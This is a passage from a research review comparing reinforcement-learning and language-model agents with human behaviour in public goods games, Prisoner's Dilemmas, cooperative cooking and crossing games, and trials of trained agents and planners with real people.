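Bühren and colleagues conclude that their model can replicate human behaviour. It reproduces the behaviour of high contributors well, but this was almost guaranteed because one of the motives rewards an agent for contributing. Small changes in the weights can also greatly affect contributions. In a separate test, agents with weights of 0.70 on their own payoff and 0.30 on their own contribution settled at medium contributions, while agents with weights of 0.66 and 0.34 contributed a lot.

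The model did much worse on the low contributors, who are a harder test. The simulated low contributors were purely selfish, so they ignored the mild fine and earned less than half as much as people did. Under the severe fine they contributed everything, while people contributed only 84 tokens. Bühren and colleagues therefore added a second kind of low contributor whose goals also include earning more than the others, but these agents contributed almost nothing under the severe fine and lost money. A mixture of the two kinds might match the human average, but the proportions would have to be adjusted too.

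When the agents could vote, the selfish ones chose the severe fine 82% of the time and the high contributors usually chose no fine. People voted like this only if the experimenters had told them how much their groupmates had contributed at the start. The agents had no such information, so their votes did not match those of people in the same condition. The agents also had 1,600 rounds to learn, while people had 24.

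### Learners with no social motive

Like Burton-Chellew and West, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) tried to explain human cooperation without a social motive. For *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, they had 200 Japanese students play 20 rounds of a public goods game and 20 of a Prisoner's Dilemma, both in groups of four. Half the students kept the same partners and half got new ones every round.

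The researchers compared four models of how a person chooses what to do next. In the conditional cooperation model, the choice depends on how much the others cooperated in the last round. The "moody" version adds the person's own last choice. In the other two models, the person learns only from their own payoffs. The Bush–Mosteller model makes a person more likely to repeat an action that paid more than some reference level, and the Roth–Erev model keeps a running score for every possible action. The table shows each model's mean squared error on a scale where full cooperation is 1.

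| Model | Public goods, same group | Public goods, new groups | Prisoner's Dilemma, same group | Prisoner's Dilemma, new groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperation | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Bush–Mosteller | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Roth–Erev | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The two payoff learners did about as well as the moody rule in the public goods game, and at least as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish learner can look like a conditional cooperator because contributing earns more when others contribute too, and the higher payoff makes the learner more likely to contribute again.

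But these results don't establish that people learn this way. The largest improvement in the public goods game came from adding a person's own last choice, which suggests that people often repeat their choices. The best-fitting reference level in the Bush–Mosteller model was below the lowest possible payoff, so the model treated every result as a success and always reinforced what the person had just done. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from habit, or from lasting differences between generous and selfish people.

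Horita and colleagues also fitted every model separately to each game and condition, then scored it on the same decisions used to fit it. The same students played both games, so the researchers could have fitted a model to one game and used it to predict the other. Accurate prediction would have been difficult, because a student's average cooperation in one game correlated with their average in the other at only 0.28 when groups stayed together and 0.58 when groups changed.

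A model can reproduce the effect of productivity on cooperation for the wrong reason. In *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning*, Tamura and Morita (2024) trained agents to estimate the long-run value of contributing and of not contributing from their own payoffs alone. The agents cooperated more in larger groups and at a higher MPCR, much as people did in Isaac and Walker's experiments. Tamura and Morita traced this to errors in the estimates. If m is the MPCR and n is the number of agents, an agent gains 1 − m each round by not contributing, while the others' choices can change its payoff by up to m(n − 1). With four agents and m = 0.4, these amounts are 0.6 and 1.2. With 20 agents and m = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 9.5, so the agents could hardly tell which choice was better and chose almost at random.

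Cooperation therefore levelled off near 50%, even in groups of 1,000. In an earlier experiment with groups of 40, people contributed more than half of their money on average, which this model cannot explain. A model can match average contributions, and even how they change with group size, without having the right mechanism. The mechanism matters in practice because showing players more clearly what each contribution costs them should reduce cooperation if it comes from errors like these, but not if it comes from altruism.

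Hou, She and colleagues (2025) combine learning from experience with imitation in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*. Each player in their model has a fixed set of neighbours. A player revising its choice either copies a neighbour, with some preference for successful ones, or tries the opposite action for a while and keeps it if the payoff is higher. Cooperation can earn a higher payoff in a long trial because neighbours may start to copy it.

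Hou and colleagues use the model to explain two experiments with opposite results. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, people explored defection more often than cooperation, and cooperation fell below 30%. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, people explored cooperation more often, and fixed networks helped sustain it. The model can produce both patterns, depending on its settings. Since the model was not fitted to either experiment and nothing outside it determines how long a trial lasts, neither result supports it much. Hou and colleagues argue that directly comparing the model with the data may not always be meaningful, partly because people in experiments all choose at once while players in the model revise one at a time.

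The better evidence for the model is its response to a change in payoffs. Rand and colleagues found that people explored defection more, and cooperation less, when the benefit of cooperating was low relative to its cost and the number of neighbours. The model changes in the same direction, though Hou and colleagues did not test whether the size of the change matches that in people.

### Estimating a social reward from choices

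Researchers can estimate a weight from what people do instead of choosing it by hand. Wu, Fu and colleagues did this in *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas* (2026), with 127 adolescents and 134 adults who played 120 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The participants believed that their partner was a person, but it was a program following a schedule. Each player got 4 tokens if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 6 and the cooperator got nothing.

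Defecting therefore always earned 2 tokens more. The model adds a bonus ω for cooperating with a partner who also cooperates. If a person expects the partner to cooperate with probability p, then

value of cooperating = p(4 + ω)

value of defecting = 4p + 2

and cooperating is worthwhile when ω is greater than 2/p. Someone who expects cooperation 78% of the time needs an ω of about 2.6 tokens, while someone who expects it 20% of the time needs 10. In the best-fitting version, people update p after every round, at different speeds for pleasant and unpleasant surprises. It beat seven other models on a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

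Adolescents had a lower average ω than adults, but they had similar expectations and rated the partner as similarly cooperative. They cooperated clearly less than adults only after the partner had cooperated. Wu and colleagues conclude that this is because adolescents value reciprocity less, rather than because they misjudge their partners. The ratings are good evidence that expectations were similar, because they don't depend on the model.

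The meaning of ω is less certain, because in this game a person who dislikes being ahead can behave exactly like one who enjoys mutual cooperation. Someone who defects against a cooperator is 6 tokens ahead, which lowers their utility by 6β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If they don't mind being behind, the value of cooperating minus that of defecting is 6βp − 2. In Wu and colleagues' model, this difference is ωp − 2, which is the same when ω = 6β. Wu and colleagues' test of inequality aversion did not rule out this explanation. Their inequality-aversion model fitted worse than a simple version of the bonus, but it fixed p at one half and compared average payoffs instead of the payoffs in each outcome.

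Changing the payoffs would separate the two motives. If a cooperator lost 4 tokens to a defector instead of getting nothing, the defector would be 10 tokens ahead, so a dislike of being ahead would matter more while ω would stay the same. The existing data would also allow a simpler check, which is to fit the model to one half of the game and predict the other. The partner cooperated 78% of the time in one half and switched between 20% and 80% in the other, but Wu and colleagues fitted the model to both halves together.

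### Language models as players

A language-model agent usually gets no training on the game. A program describes the rules and the previous rounds in text, and the model writes its choice. Any tendency to cooperate comes from its training text and from later training on feedback about its answers. Since the training text may include reports of famous experiments, an agent that behaves like the participants may be repeating a known result.

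*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares language-model agents with people in a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Each player chose one action toward all of their neighbours, and earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and otherwise nothing. The researchers tried nine downloadable models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, then chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to people's. The match on the grid therefore partly reflects this choice, and the other three conditions are a better test. One used an uneven network, with between two and 16 neighbours per player. The other two used the grid and the uneven network, but changed the connections at random every round.

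| Condition | People's average cooperation | Spread between people | Agents' average cooperation | Spread between agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, fixed | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, fixed | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, changing | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points. On the fixed networks, the agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did, and the shape of the network made little difference for either group. But changing the connections lowered people's cooperation on both networks and raised the agents' cooperation on the uneven one. This difference is only weak evidence against the agents. Horita and colleagues point out that everyone in the human experiment played on the fixed network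 first, so people may have cooperated less later because of experience.

The individual results are clearer. In three of the four conditions, the agents were much more alike than the people were. On the fixed uneven network, simulated players that each cooperated randomly at the average human rate matched the range of people's individual behaviour better than the agents did.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently than people did. After agents defected on the fixed grid, they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people. After they cooperated, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced this gap to about 26 points. Although their average looks reasonable, these agents would be a poor guide to any policy that relies on cooperation spreading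 between neighbours.

The other language models produced very different levels of cooperation, as did altered versions of the same model. A result from one model or version is therefore weak evidence about language-model agents in general.

### The right start and the wrong ending

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 small downloadable models through five games, with 9,115 runs in total. One game was the usual public goods game, with four players and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. In the first round, eight of 11 models contributed within 10 percentage points of the human average of about 50%. By the tenth round, when people contribute about 15%, no model was within 10 points of the human average. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and three did not change. The only model that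 declined had started at 15%.

Even a first-round match with human data can be superficial. Qwen3-14B contributed half of its tokens on average in both the first and the last round, with almost no variation between runs. That matches the human average for the first round, but individual people's contributions vary widely.

Even simple programmed conditional cooperators reproduced the decline in the same game, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%. Contributions by a Roth–Erev learner, the kind of model that fitted the Japanese students well, fell by only three percentage points. The different settings may partly explain this, but a model can also predict individual choices well and still simulate a whole game poorly. When researchers predict a person's next choice from that person's real history, earlier prediction errors don't carry forward, whereas in a simulation each error affects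 later rounds.

When the agents could fine each other, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by as much as 53 percentage points. Contributions fell most in the models whose agents spent the most on fines. Fines usually raise contributions among people, so someone using these agents to decide whether to introduce fines could easily get the wrong answer.

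Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that the familiar human behaviour was no longer advantageous. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always earned more, even in the final round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds. In an ultimatum game where rejecting an offer earned 40 points, only one of the 12 models rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Listing the two actions in the opposite order, which should not matter, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

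All of these models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how stronger models behave.

### Changing the risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five production models in a game based on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, every player has probability p of losing whatever they have left.

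An equal share of the target is 20 units per person. If everyone pays it, each member keeps 20 units for certain, and if no one pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk. Paying is therefore better on average only when 20 is more than 40(1 − p), which happens when the risk is above one half. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

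Six copies of each model played together, first with a basic prompt and later with one stating that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average total contribution per agent, out of 40 units.

| Model | No risk, basic prompt | 10% and 90% risk combined, basic prompt | No risk, own payoff stated | 10% risk, own payoff stated | 90% risk, own payoff stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
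| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the basic prompt, every model except Grok contributed almost the same amount at all positive levels of risk. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk. Neither caution nor altruism can explain these no-risk contributions, because there was nothing to lose and the pool is never shared out, so they helped nobody. Great caution could explain contributing at a risk of 10%, since an unlucky player loses everything. Stating the goal removed most of the no-risk contributions in three of the four models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk.

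Averages were misleading here too. Qwen agents contributed about 18 units each, close to the equal share of 20, but reached the target in only 2% of games. They typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. This also made groups with other models fail more often. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

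Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, outside the game, whether paying the equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Asking a language model which choice is best is therefore a poor way to find out what drives its choices.

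### Results that come from the design

The basic prompt in this game said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Huynh and colleagues removed the hints to test whether they caused the cooperation. No model contributed less without them, and Qwen's contributions nearly doubled, to 34.7 units.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six requirements for simulated societies of language models. Agents should have distinct profiles, interact with each other, and remember what has happened. Prompts should influence the outcome as little as possible, agents should not know what the experiment is testing, and researchers should check the results against realistic human data. Huynh and colleagues' agents interacted and saw the full history, but had no individual profiles, and the basic prompt named the type of game. The network experiment used the labels "green"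 and "brown" for its two actions to make the game harder to recognize.

The six requirements are more useful as a list of things to vary, because a society could meet all of them and still behave unlike people. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents had to agree on one name from a list of ten. Agents from six models agreed almost at once, apparently without negotiation. But every agent had seen the names in the same order, which hid much of the negotiation. When each agent got its own shuffled list, most of the models still reached agreement but took roughly one and a half to two and a half times as long.

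Similarly, a group's success in a game is no evidence that a social reward works if the game only looks like a social dilemma, as Externality Mushrooms did.

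## Trained agents and learned rules tried on people

Researchers can also take an agent or a rule from a simulation and try it on people. A few teams have done this with good results, but their agents mostly worked with people on tasks in which nobody could gain by slacking. People did face a real social dilemma under the best-tested rule, but that rule came from a simulation whose players copied human behaviour and had no rewards of any kind.

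### Sharing a kitchen

Much of the research on agents as partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Each delivery gives both players the same reward.

The simplest way to train an agent for this game is self-play, in which it practises with a copy of itself. This works very well in competitive games, because each copy keeps looking for new ways to beat the other. In a shared kitchen, the two copies settle into a habit, such as always walking clockwise round the counter, and have no reason to try anything else, so the agent never learns what to do with a partner who walks the other way. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a model of a human player instead, and these agents did better with people than agents trained by self-play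 did.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a large variety of artificial partners. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and saved every agent before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. A new agent then practised with all 96 saved versions, which varied in habits because of their different starts and in skill because they were saved at different stages. These partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

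Each of 114 people then played 20 one-minute rounds with agents trained in various ways. Teams with the new agent delivered more soup on average than teams with any other kind of agent, and people preferred it as a partner. Without the unskilled practice partners in training, the agent's deliveries with an artificial stand-in for a human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per episode, and it also did significantly worse with people. The unskilled partners probably helped because people stood still much of the time, which skilled agents rarely do. One participant noticed that some partners got stuck until the participant moved out of their way.

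The new agent also did better than one trained with a model of human play. But that model had learned from only about ten minutes of play in each kitchen, so the comparison does not show how well that approach would work with more human data.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play in a huge number of randomly generated kitchens, varying the kitchens instead of the partners. A toy game illustrates why this might help. Two agents score when they stand on opposite goal squares. If the squares never move, an agent can learn to go up every time, which fails with a partner that has learned the same thing. If the squares and starting positions keep changing, a fixed habit fails, and the agent has to watch where its partner is going.

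The researchers tested these agents with 80 people in two kitchens that the agents had never seen. The agents scored higher with people than agents trained in those kitchens by Strouse and colleagues' method, but lower than agents trained there by a third method, E3T, with a partner that sometimes acted at random. However, people found the agents trained across many kitchens more adaptable and less frustrating than the E3T agents, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person lowers the score when the person is playing badly. Because the highest-scoring agents were not the partners people liked best, a trial in Clean Up should include questions about people's partners as well as a count of apples.

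These experiments test coordination, which is a different skill from giving something up for others. When both players receive the same reward, even a purely selfish agent benefits from helping. A cook gives up nothing by fetching a dish, while a player in Clean Up gives up apples by going to clean the river. Agents that share the cleaning do need to coordinate, because they have to notice when a partner leaves the river. But an agent that predicts people well could also use this skill to free-ride, as trained agents can in the *Melting Pot 2.0* test with bots that always clean.

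### Who goes first at a crossing

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the Escape Room agents) uses a game in which the players' interests differ somewhat. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. Each starts with 50 points and loses some while speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, both lose their points, and the vehicle then loses another 100 and the pedestrian another 150.

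As in Chicken, each player would rather go first, but a collision is far worse for both than giving way. A player who expects the other to keep going should give way even if they care only about their own score, so giving way is much weaker evidence of altruism than cleaning a river.

The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared games in which the pair scored well with games that went badly. They describe three principles of good coordination. The outcome should become predictable early, one player should claim priority while the other yields, and both should respect the advantage of whoever is closer or faster.

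To measure the first principle, they trained a network on the human games to estimate the probability p of each possible outcome, which are that the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or they collide. The uncertainty at any moment is

h = −Σ p × log₂ p

This is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. The researchers summed it over the whole game and found that a total of 5.27 separated the best games from the rest.

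For the second principle, the researchers used how far and how fast the players had moved to calculate a social value orientation angle for each player. In the best games, the two angles added up to about 90 degrees. But a player who slows down out of fear of a crash gets the same angle as one who slows down out of kindness. The sum therefore shows whether the players' movements fit together, and is only weak evidence of how much either cares about the other.

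Yang and colleagues then wrote the three principles into the prompts of language models. These models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the choices of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four prompts. The first prompt only described the game. The second also told the model to infer the other player's intention before acting, the third told it to put avoiding collisions first, and the fourth contained the three principles.

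In a trial with 24 new people, who played 72 games each, the network trained on the fourth prompt did best. The combined score of the person and the network was nearly four times as high as with the first prompt, 51% higher than with the second and 12% higher than with the third. People also earned the most points themselves with this network, averaging 68.

These results suggest that avoiding collisions accounts for most of the improvement over the first prompt. The combined score was also 43% higher than that of two people playing together, but this comparison is less reliable. The human pairs were different people in an earlier experiment, which paid players according to their rank and so gave them little reason to help a partner.

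### Norms as a reward

The networks that played with people copied a language model's choices and had no reward of their own. Separately, Yang and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning agents, one with an ordinary reward and one whose reward had extra terms for following the norms. The table shows the weight on each term.

| Reward or penalty | Ordinary agent | Agent with norms |
| --- | --- | --- |
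| Own final score, per point | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Progress along the path | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Rise in own expected score, per 100 points | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Penalty for changing speed | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Penalty for switching between actions | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Penalty for the probability of a collision | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Rise in both players' expected scores, per 100 points | – | 0.010 |
| Penalty for total uncertainty above 5.27 | – | 0.010 |
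| Penalty for angles that do not add up to 90 degrees | – | 0.020 |

The researchers based the form of the reward on their analysis of human play and chose the weights by testing a grid of values against 5% of the human games, so the agent learned only its behaviour. The formula has no separate term for the third principle, respecting the other player's advantage.

The agent's reward gives very little weight to its partner's score. The agent receives 0.020 for each point of its own final score, but only 0.010 for each rise of 100 points in the players' combined expected score. Over a whole game, before discounting, a point for the partner is worth about one two-hundredth as much to the agent as a point for itself (w is about 0.005 in the notation of the public goods game). The penalties for uncertainty and mismatched angles apply at every step and can add up to much more. This social reward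 therefore mainly teaches the agent to behave predictably and fit in with the other player's movements, and hardly encourages it to give anything up for its partner.

In a tournament between ten programs, the agent with norms had the highest individual score and the highest combined score with its partners. During training, its estimated probability of collision fell to about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary agent. But the researchers had also doubled its penalty for collision risk, so some of this difference may not be due to norms.

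This agent never played with people. In the human trial, a language model received the norms as instructions. The tournament tested the norms as rewards, but only among programs. These results therefore provide no direct evidence that people would cooperate well with an agent trained on this social reward.

### An energy market without people

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) had no human participants, despite its title. Equations and learning programs represent the households, including those that do not use an artificial agent.

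In the simplest example, two households want to run an appliance at the same time. If both do, high demand raises the price and each pays $500. If one waits, each pays $250 for electricity, but the household that waits also bears inconvenience worth $300. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but the household that waits ends up $50 worse off. Taking turns would reduce the average cost to $400 each.

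The researchers give an agent a bonus when it has given something up and when both its own costs and the population's are below average:

bonus = Ω × (cost of cooperating / own total cost)

The cost of cooperating is how much more the agent paid than it would have under its best selfish choice. The designer sets Ω to a large number, and a larger Ω makes the agent accept a higher cost to cooperate. This reward requires only prices and total demand, so it is more practical than one that requires everyone's private costs.

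In a mathematical model of two large populations, the bonus made turn-taking common even when future outcomes carried little weight. Costs fell by about 25%. When only one population had the bonus, both still had lower costs than when neither had it, but the population without it sometimes gained more.

The populations with the bonus avoid large losses because of the strategies the model allows. Apart from always using its preferred time, an agent can only copy the other side's last choice, starting by either waiting or not waiting. If it waits first and the other side never does, it loses out once and then stops waiting. But real households might not notice that anyone had waited for them, or might take advantage of it in ways the model leaves out. Perera and colleagues therefore show that the bonus could work if households learn as the model assumes, but not whether they do.

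### A sharing rule trained on copies of people

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence for transfer as mechanism. In its game, four players share a pool that starts with 200 tokens. Each round, a rule decides how many tokens each player receives, and the players return as many as they like and keep the rest. Returned tokens grow by 40% as they go back into the pool, which holds at most 200. The game ends early if the pool runs out.

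If the rule hands out all 200 tokens every round, the group can refill the pool by returning about 143 and keeping 57 each time. If the players keep everything, they get 200 tokens once and then nothing, so the group is better off after four rounds if it keeps refilling the pool. But each player gains by letting the others return tokens. Each returned token adds 1.4 tokens to the pool, and if the rule always divides the pool equally, the player who returned it gets back only 0.35 in the next round, slightly less than the 0.4 in the usual public goods game.

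The researchers compared several simple rules of the form

player's share = w × (pool / 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (player's last return / everyone's last returns)

(This w is unrelated to altruism.) With w = 1, everyone receives the same share, so free-riders lose nothing compared with the others. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what players returned, so someone who returns nothing even once receives nothing for the rest of the game. A third rule used w = 0.5.

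To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues first collected several hundred games in which people played under different values of w. They trained neural networks to imitate these players, then used reinforcement learning to train a planner that divided the pool among the simulated players. The planner's reward was the total tokens the players kept over the whole game. They then tested the planner and the three simple rules on 640 new people, with 40 groups of four for each rule.

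| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds with at least one player still receiving tokens | Games that lasted 40 rounds with all four | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

A Gini coefficient of zero means everyone kept the same amount. Inequality was low under the first two rules partly because most of their games collapsed early, leaving everyone with little. Koster and colleagues report that people kept about 150% more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the three. But almost two thirds of the planner's games still lost at least one player or collapsed.

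The planner usually stopped giving tokens to a player who returned too little, but only for one to five rounds, and then brought the player back with a generous share. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. Koster and colleagues turned this second habit into a simple formula:

w = (pool / 200)²²

With 180 tokens in the pool, w is about 0.10 and the shares are almost proportional. With 195, w is about 0.57, so more than half of the pool is divided equally. The high exponent matters because a player who comes back while the pool is small receives too little to contribute much.

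In a second experiment, the formula and the planner both did better than the proportional rule, with no clear difference in total earnings between the two. The researchers then trained new imitations on data from 453 more groups, and a new planner on those imitations. In a third experiment with 80 groups per rule, the new planner produced higher total earnings than the formula, but also more inequality. People found the formula fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played with it again.

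The advantage remained once people were no longer new to the game. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new planner and fell under the proportional rule. This is encouraging because people in public goods games often cooperate less as they gain experience.

The imitations also predicted people's behavior under rules absent from their training data, including the formula. This is good evidence that the simulations transfer to people in the sense of predicting what they do. But every experiment had four players, a pool of 200 and growth of 40%, so the tests don't show whether the predictions would hold if cooperation were more or less productive.

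### Why the human data matter

A planner learns whatever works on its simulated players. If those players are selfish learners that need thousands of games to connect an exclusion with their own behaviour, nothing in training leads the planner to discover that excluding someone for three rounds can be enough. If the players have a strong built-in dislike of falling behind, the planner may learn to rely on a motive that many people lack. Simulated players that imitate people at least start with people's typical mistakes, free-riding and reactions to an unfair share.

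This is consistent with Strouse and colleagues' success without human data. In a kitchen with a shared reward, people and the agent have the same goal, so varied practice partners can cover most of what a person might do. In a dilemma, how people respond to being treated badly also matters, and a designer can't learn which responses are common from varied partners alone.

But human data can mislead an agent that only copies them. When Yang and colleagues trained networks to imitate human players in the crossing game, the network trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. Similarly, a planner trained only on groups that cooperate well would have little chance to learn how to respond to a free-rider.

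The argument for using human data is good, but Koster and colleagues did not train a comparison planner on players simulated without human data, so their experiments do not measure how much the data helped. McKee and colleagues applied a similar approach to social networks in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), where a planner trained in simulation recommended which ties between people to make or break.

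### Which agents had a social reward

| Trained agent or rule | Social reward | Tried on people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking agents of Strouse and colleagues | none, but both players get the same reward | yes |
| Cooking agents of Jha and colleagues | none, but both players get the same reward | yes |
| Yang and colleagues' copies of a language model | none; the norms are in the prompt | yes |
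| Yang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent | yes | no |
| Energy agents of Perera and colleagues | yes | no |
| Planner of Koster and colleagues | the players' total earnings are its whole reward | yes |

None of the agents that played alongside people had a social reward, and the agents that had one played only with programs or equations. The planner is a special case because its only objective is the players' earnings. It has no earnings of its own to give up, so its success does not show that an agent can learn to accept a loss. The players it trained with had no social reward. The reputation agents in Clean Up had one, but the researchers only compared them with people and never had them play together.

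These trials are therefore not direct evidence of how well an agent with a social reward cooperates with people in a social dilemma. A direct test would put one such agent in a Clean Up group with four people, then compare the results with groups in which the fifth player is a person or an agent trained only on its own score.

### When people know that others may use AI

An artificial agent can also affect a group just because people know about it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), people played one round of the usual public goods game. The experimenters told everyone in the two main conditions not to use AI. In one condition, participants knew that the ban also applied to the rest of their group. In the other, they learned that some group members might be using AI to help them decide.

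Participants contributed an average of 9.53 of their 20 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39, about 22% less, when they could not use it but others might. The evidence for a drop is only moderate, with about 80 people in each condition and a one-sided p-value of 0.042. People may also have been reacting to the unequal ban rather than to AI. A condition in which others could use a different aid, such as a calculator or a human adviser, would help to separate these explanations.

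People's expectations of others' contributions hardly changed, falling from 7.79 to 7.28 tokens. What they thought others would consider appropriate fell more clearly, from 8.64 to 6.61. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. The share of conditional cooperators stayed about the same, but these people responded less strongly to higher contributions from others.

Whether AI would really make others less generous depends on which system they use. Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two chatbots for advice on the game 100 times. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times.

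A simulation without people could not have revealed this effect. Knowing that someone may use AI changes neither the payoffs nor the available actions. In the Clean Up model, for example, an agent's social reward depends only on how much everyone has cleaned, so a label saying that another player uses AI would not change that reward. A designer could make the reward depend on the label, but only data from people can show in which direction and how strongly it should. Even experienced researchers can guess wrong. Atella-Suri and Kube correctly predicted that possible AI use would lower contributions in the public goods game. They also predicted that it would increase effort in a second game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's return, but effort fell there too.

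The effect may be weaker once people can see how their group behaves. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed three people and one simple program in a ten-round public goods game. They told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and let others believe it was human. Contributions differed by 0.4 tokens out of 100 between the two conditions, with a 90% confidence interval from about 4 tokens lower to 3 tokens higher with the AI label. This interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because the analysis treats the three people in a group as independent although they influenced each other.

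Participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had done. Whether the program contributed everything or nothing in every round also made no significant difference. The lack of a label effect is therefore good evidence about anonymous groups in which people see only totals, but not about Clean Up, where everyone can watch one player stay in the orchard. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people might react to the label if they could identify the AI's contributions. They also cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

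Trials of trained agents should tell participants whether they are playing with a person or a program. In the crossing game, Yang and colleagues let participants believe that they would sometimes face another person, and nobody suspected that every partner was a program. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), as described by Atella-Suri and Kube, found that people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated more with bots than with other people, but only until they learned that they were playing with bots.
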